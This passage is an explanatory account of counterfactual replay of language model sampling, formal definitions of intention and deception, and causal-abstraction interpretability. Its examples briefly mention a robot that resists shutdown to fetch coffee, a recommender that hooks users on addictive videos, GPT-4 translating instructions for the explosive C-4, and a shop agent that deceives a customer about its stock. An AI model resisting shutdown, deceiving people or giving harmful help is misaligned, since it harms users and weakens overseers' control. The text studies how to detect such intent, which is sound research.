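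| Rude | −0.80 + 0.20 = −0.60 | −0.60 + 0.50 = −0.10 | replace |

So a rude customer would have got a replacement in this run. If the change had instead raised the probability of "refund" to 0.7, as in an example by Chatzi and colleagues, the model would have chosen "refund" again whatever the noise was.

Usually nobody records the sampling noise, but the agent's reply gives some information about it. The agent writes "refund" after the polite complaint in 60 of every 100 runs, and in 45 of those 60 it would also write "refund" after the rude one with the same noise. So if the agent wrote "refund" to the polite customer, the probability that it would have done so for a rude one is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. If we instead sampled a reply to the rude complaint with new noise, the probability of "refund" would be 0.45.

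For a longer text, Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise one token at a time.

1. Draw a value for the winning total from its Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw totals for all the other tokens, each limited to values below the winning one.
3. Subtract the network's scores from the totals. What remains is noise that would have produced this text.

They then change the prompt or the network and generate again with this noise, drawing new noise only if the new text runs longer than the old one. Many values of the noise fit the same text, so repeating this can produce several different counterfactual texts. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator at every step, which gives a single counterfactual text but works only for text that they generated themselves.

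### What replay has found

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and loses everything. They then renamed her Maeve and reran the model with the same sampling noise. The new story began with the same sentences, but Maeve used the island's wish to bring back her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last words of the story. Across 4,000 edits to answers from two models, text generated with the original noise stayed closer to the original than freshly sampled text did.

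The researchers also used replay to look for bias. They had Llama 3 write census entries for fictional people, then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the entry. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the two groups in the original entries would have missed this, because their median incomes were identical.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the network instead of the prompt, editing GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, to place the Louvre in Rome. A precise edit should leave unrelated sentences alone, but when they replayed continuations of random Wikipedia sentences, this edit and a similar one about koalas changed 10–15% of the text. Other methods of altering a model changed more. Part of the change occurs because one different token alters the probabilities of all the later ones.

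The edit also changed its target inconsistently. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome in the counterfactual version, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Some of those that placed it in Rome also changed other details, including one in which the museum's founder became a pope.

An agent also acts on an environment, which has randomness of its own. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) models an agent's run as a chain from the user's prompt to the action, the environment's feedback and the agent's report. The functions for the action and the report describe how the language model works, but someone has to supply a model of the environment. For example, if the shop's agent checks a stock database, replaying the run with a different query requires knowing what the database would have returned.

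*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a simpler method to find which step made an agent fail. It changes one step, such as an action or a tool's result, and lets the agent continue several times with fresh randomness. This measures the effect of an intervention rather than a counterfactual. A developer learns how often the change would help from that point on, which is what they need to fix the agent, but not whether it would have helped in the run that failed. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the general point that without a well-calibrated estimate of the exogenous factors, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

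### Other samplers, other answers

Gumbel-max is one of many ways to pick tokens with given probabilities. Another is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw one random number in that range, and pick the token whose interval contains it. The two methods give the same counterfactuals when there are only two tokens, but can give different ones when there are more. With more than two tokens, the interval method's counterfactuals can also depend on the order in which the tokens are listed.

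The table uses probabilities from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which introduced the Gumbel-max model for medical decisions. Suppose the shop's agent wrote "refund", one of four possible replies. The last three columns give the probability of each reply under the edited prompt, with the same noise.

| Reply | Original prompt | Edited prompt | Intervals, in this order | Intervals, last two swapped | Gumbel-max |
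|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| refund | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| replace | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| escalate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |

For any given prompt, all three samplers produce each reply with the same probability, so no experiment on the replies could distinguish them, as with the two storm models.

Oberst and Sontag object to the first interval result because the edit made "replace" less likely and left "refund" as likely as before, yet the reply switched to "replace". Their counterfactual stability condition, which also came up in the sepsis example, rules out such a switch, and Gumbel-max satisfies the condition. Ravfogel and colleagues show that if a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to the network's score for each of three or more tokens and picks the highest total, the noise has to be Gumbel. They acknowledge that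 this form of sampler is an assumption, which they justify by its long use in models of human choice.

Other constructions also satisfy stability. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) describes a family of them that a computer can tune for a particular purpose. Chatzi and colleagues cite work by Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

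Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, tested noise models on simulated systems, not language models, where they knew the true counterfactuals. Using the wrong noise model made the error three to nine times as large, even when it fitted the data equally well, and more data did not help. Gumbel-max did badly on outcomes with a natural order, such as credit ratings, because it ignores the order. It could have the same problem with an agent that gives scores from 1 to 5.

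Unlike a patient, a language model has a sampler whose code someone can read. If the shop's software uses intervals in the first order, the correct answer is "replace", even if it looks odd, and a Gumbel-max replay describes a sampler the shop does not have. Replayed text that stays close to the original is not evidence that Gumbel-max is right, because stability favours the original tokens by design. Where no sampler existed, the choice of mechanism is entirely the analyst's, as when *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies noise recovery to students' writing.

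### Replaying the meaning instead of the words

Even with the right sampler, replaying an agent's tokens can fail to show how it would have behaved. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an adventure game in which the agent picks a numbered option. The agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. Token-level replay makes "2" more likely because the agent wrote "2" before, even though option 2 is now the opposite kind of behaviour.

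Free text has a similar problem. "I'll send your money back" and "You will receive a refund" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no tokens, so noise that favoured the words of one does little to favour the other.

Pona and colleagues therefore add a variable for what an action means in context, such as "cautious" or "courageous". Their method has three steps.

1. Label the observed action and infer the noise behind the label, without inferring the noise behind the tokens.
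2. Use that noise to find the probability of each label in the new situation.
3. Divide each label's probability among the actions that carry it, in proportion to how likely the model is to choose them.

This example assumes that the model's probabilities are those in the table and that the label's noise works like the noise in the two-token example. Hiding and running are both cautious, so the agent is cautious with probability 0.8 when it meets the bear and 0.5 when it meets the lion. If the agent was cautious with the bear, the probability that it would have been cautious with the lion is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

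| Option | With the bear | With the lion | Lion, replaying tokens | Lion, replaying meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | face it, 0.2 | cautious, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| 2 | hide, 0.5 | face it, 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.375 |
| 3 | run, 0.3 | cautious, 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works when the company doesn't disclose the network's probabilities. Its main drawback is the number of samples it needs. Pona and colleagues tested it on two writing tasks. They altered a model's internal activity so that it would write biographies of women instead of men, and they changed a word in the prompt for a Reddit comment. They measured how often the most likely label after the change differed from the original one.

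| Task | Label | Model | Changed, by meaning | Changed, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | profession | GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies | chosen by a language model | GPT2-XL | 12% | 38% |
| Comments | emotion | GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Comments | emotion | Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 37% |
| Comments | chosen by a language model | GPT2-XL | 27% | 54% |
| Comments | chosen by a language model | Llama-3.2-1B | 41% | 67% |

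These numbers show that the method works as designed, but they are weaker evidence that its counterfactuals are correct, because the method favours the original label and the test rewards keeping it. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported the changes of profession as a side effect of altering the model. If the altered model does associate women with different jobs, a method that keeps the profession the same hides a change that a developer would want to know about.

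Working with meanings still requires choosing a noise model, now for the labels, and it also requires choosing the labels. If the labels in the game were "violent" and "peaceful", hiding from the bear would lead to a different prediction about the lion.

### A definition of intention

Calling an agent "cautious" describes what it did, but people often want to know why. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with a counterfactual. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been at least as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would be at least as happy not watering them if they were sure to grow anyway.

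The definition of intention excludes side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were sure to burn anyway. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

An agent can also have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose a donation costs Alice 3, and she gains 2 from helping people, 2 from looking good and 2 from a tax deduction. Donating is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to her. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 2, but with two guaranteed it would be worth 4. The definition therefore uses the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. Any two of the benefits form such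 a set, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her and so is in no such set.

The full definition compares the agent's policy π with another policy π̂ from a reference set of policies it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes O in a particular setting of the exogenous variables if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings W that includes this one, such that

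E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with Y held in the settings W at its values under π],

and no smaller Y or W would do. Each variable can have its own set of settings. Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention, because the model has to be the agent's own view of the world. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model they are two different people, so he did not intend this death.

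The settings matter because an outcome can be partly luck. Suppose a video recommender gets a reward of 1 whenever a user watches. Half of its users want comedy and half want drama, but everyone watches addictive videos, so it shows only those and gets 1. Showing only comedy would get 0.5 on average. If the drama lovers were sure to watch anyway, showing only comedy would also get 1, so the recommender intends the drama lovers to watch. It also intends the comedy lovers to watch, by the same comparison with showing only drama. But if a user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender does not intend the video to play, because it would play whatever the recommender did.

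In this last case, Ward and colleagues correct an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. In their 2018 account, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable, the outcome is possible, and no other possible outcome is better for the agent. Suppose a sleeping user earns the recommender more than anyone else because the app runs all night. The earlier definition then implies that the recommender intends only the sleeping user to watch, and not the users it hooked, even though it cannot influence whether the sleeping user watches. Under the new definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model.

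The path test for instrumental control incentives also works for intention, and is again sound and complete. Intention concerns the reasons for the policy the agent actually chose, whereas the incentive concerns what optimal policies could gain by controlling a variable. An agent can intend means as well as ends, so a robot that acquires beans and resists shutdown in order to fetch coffee intends all three.

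### Testing for intention

Nobody can read a trained system's subjective model directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. It replaces the comparison of utilities with an experiment that does not require knowing the agent's utility function. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have had this effect, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome.

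The two definitions agree if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters when the policies are tied. If Alice loses nothing by watering, she may go on watering plants that would grow anyway, and the test would then fail to detect her intention. For their test for agents, Kenton and colleagues instead assumed that an indifferent agent always picks the same rule, so a single agent may not meet the assumptions of both tests.

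Ward and colleagues first applied the test to CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Putting a coin directly in front of this agent did not change its policy, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its policy, so it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him seek help.

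In another test, GPT-4 was told to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana".

In the last test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the behavioural definition, this change means GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. Like Louis with the pedestrian, GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding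 harm. In that case, the intention may have been real.

### When the wording changes the answer

Ward and colleagues demonstrate these tests with single conversations and report no rates. This matters because sampled answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. If a model recommends calling for help with probability 0.6 and aspirin with probability 0.4, two independent answers differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A tester who compared one answer given with the ambulance to one given without it would see a change almost half the time, even if the ambulance had no effect.

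Replaying the noise removes this kind of accident, because an unchanged prompt then always gives the same answer. Sampling each prompt many times would work equally well, and could also be done on models whose noise nobody can control.

Neither remedy deals with the wording itself. Deleting "trusty" changed the end of a story under replay, so details of a prompt that should not matter can alter the answer. A sentence that guarantees an outcome can also convey other information. For example, "An ambulance is on its way" implies that the user has taken his symptoms seriously. Suppose that GPT-4 told 90 of 100 users to call for help, but only 20 when the ambulance sentence was added. The drop would be much better evidence of intention if an irrelevant sentence of the same length left the number near 90, and if several wordings of the guarantee had the same effect. Even then, a large and reliable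 change can be given the wrong explanation, as the C-4 case shows.

Deception is harder to establish than intention because it also involves beliefs. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023) says that one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent does not believe to be true. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that only one lamp is left when there are fifty. This was a mistake if the agent misread the stock database. The agent deceived her if it knew the number and would not have said this to a customer who already believed it.

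The definition's treatment of side effects leaves a gap. Under this definition, an agent does not deceive someone if it knows its words will mislead her but gains nothing from her false belief. Ward and colleagues mention a 2023 study of lying by language models that left intention out of its definition altogether because it "is not clearly defined for LLMs".

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* also infers an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, by checking whether it acts as though it had observed that something is true. A test for deception therefore has to infer both belief and intention from how the agent's answers change, and either inference can be wrong, as in the C-4 case.

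### Are the variables in the network?

Researchers could settle such cases by looking inside the network for the variables in the diagram, for instance by checking whether GPT-4 represented the French text as instructions for a bomb. Under causal abstraction, the relation Jørgensen and colleagues used to treat a group as a single agent, activity in the network matches a variable in the diagram only if changing that activity has the same effect as changing the variable. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction into a theory of how to interpret neural networks.

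In the usual experiment, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. In the banana game, they could look for activity that represents whether the user has said "monkey". If they copied that activity from a conversation where the user had said the word into one where he hadn't, the agent should move on to hinting at bananas.

More than one explanation can match the same network. For example, a small network can add three numbers, a, b and c, by copying them into three middle-layer units and summing those units at the output. One explanation is that it first calculates a + b and then adds c. If we treat the first two units as the variable "a + b" and replace their values with those from another run, the output changes exactly as this explanation predicts. If we instead treat the last two units as "b + c", the same test supports the explanation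 that the network adds b and c first. Both explanations pass even though the network calculates neither sum separately.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in small networks trained to calculate simple logical functions. They listed every candidate explanation of these networks. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

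Denis Sutter and colleagues proved more generally in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any function, however complicated, to translate between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The models could not do this task, so the match came from the translation.

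Researchers therefore usually allow only linear translations, in which a variable corresponds to certain directions in the network's activity. A match is then stronger evidence, because far fewer algorithms will fit, but this relies on the assumption that networks store information in this way. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. In the biographies, a linear change meant to alter only a person's gender also altered their profession. The directions may represent more than gender, or the model may use gender to choose a profession, and the altered biographies are consistent with both explanations.
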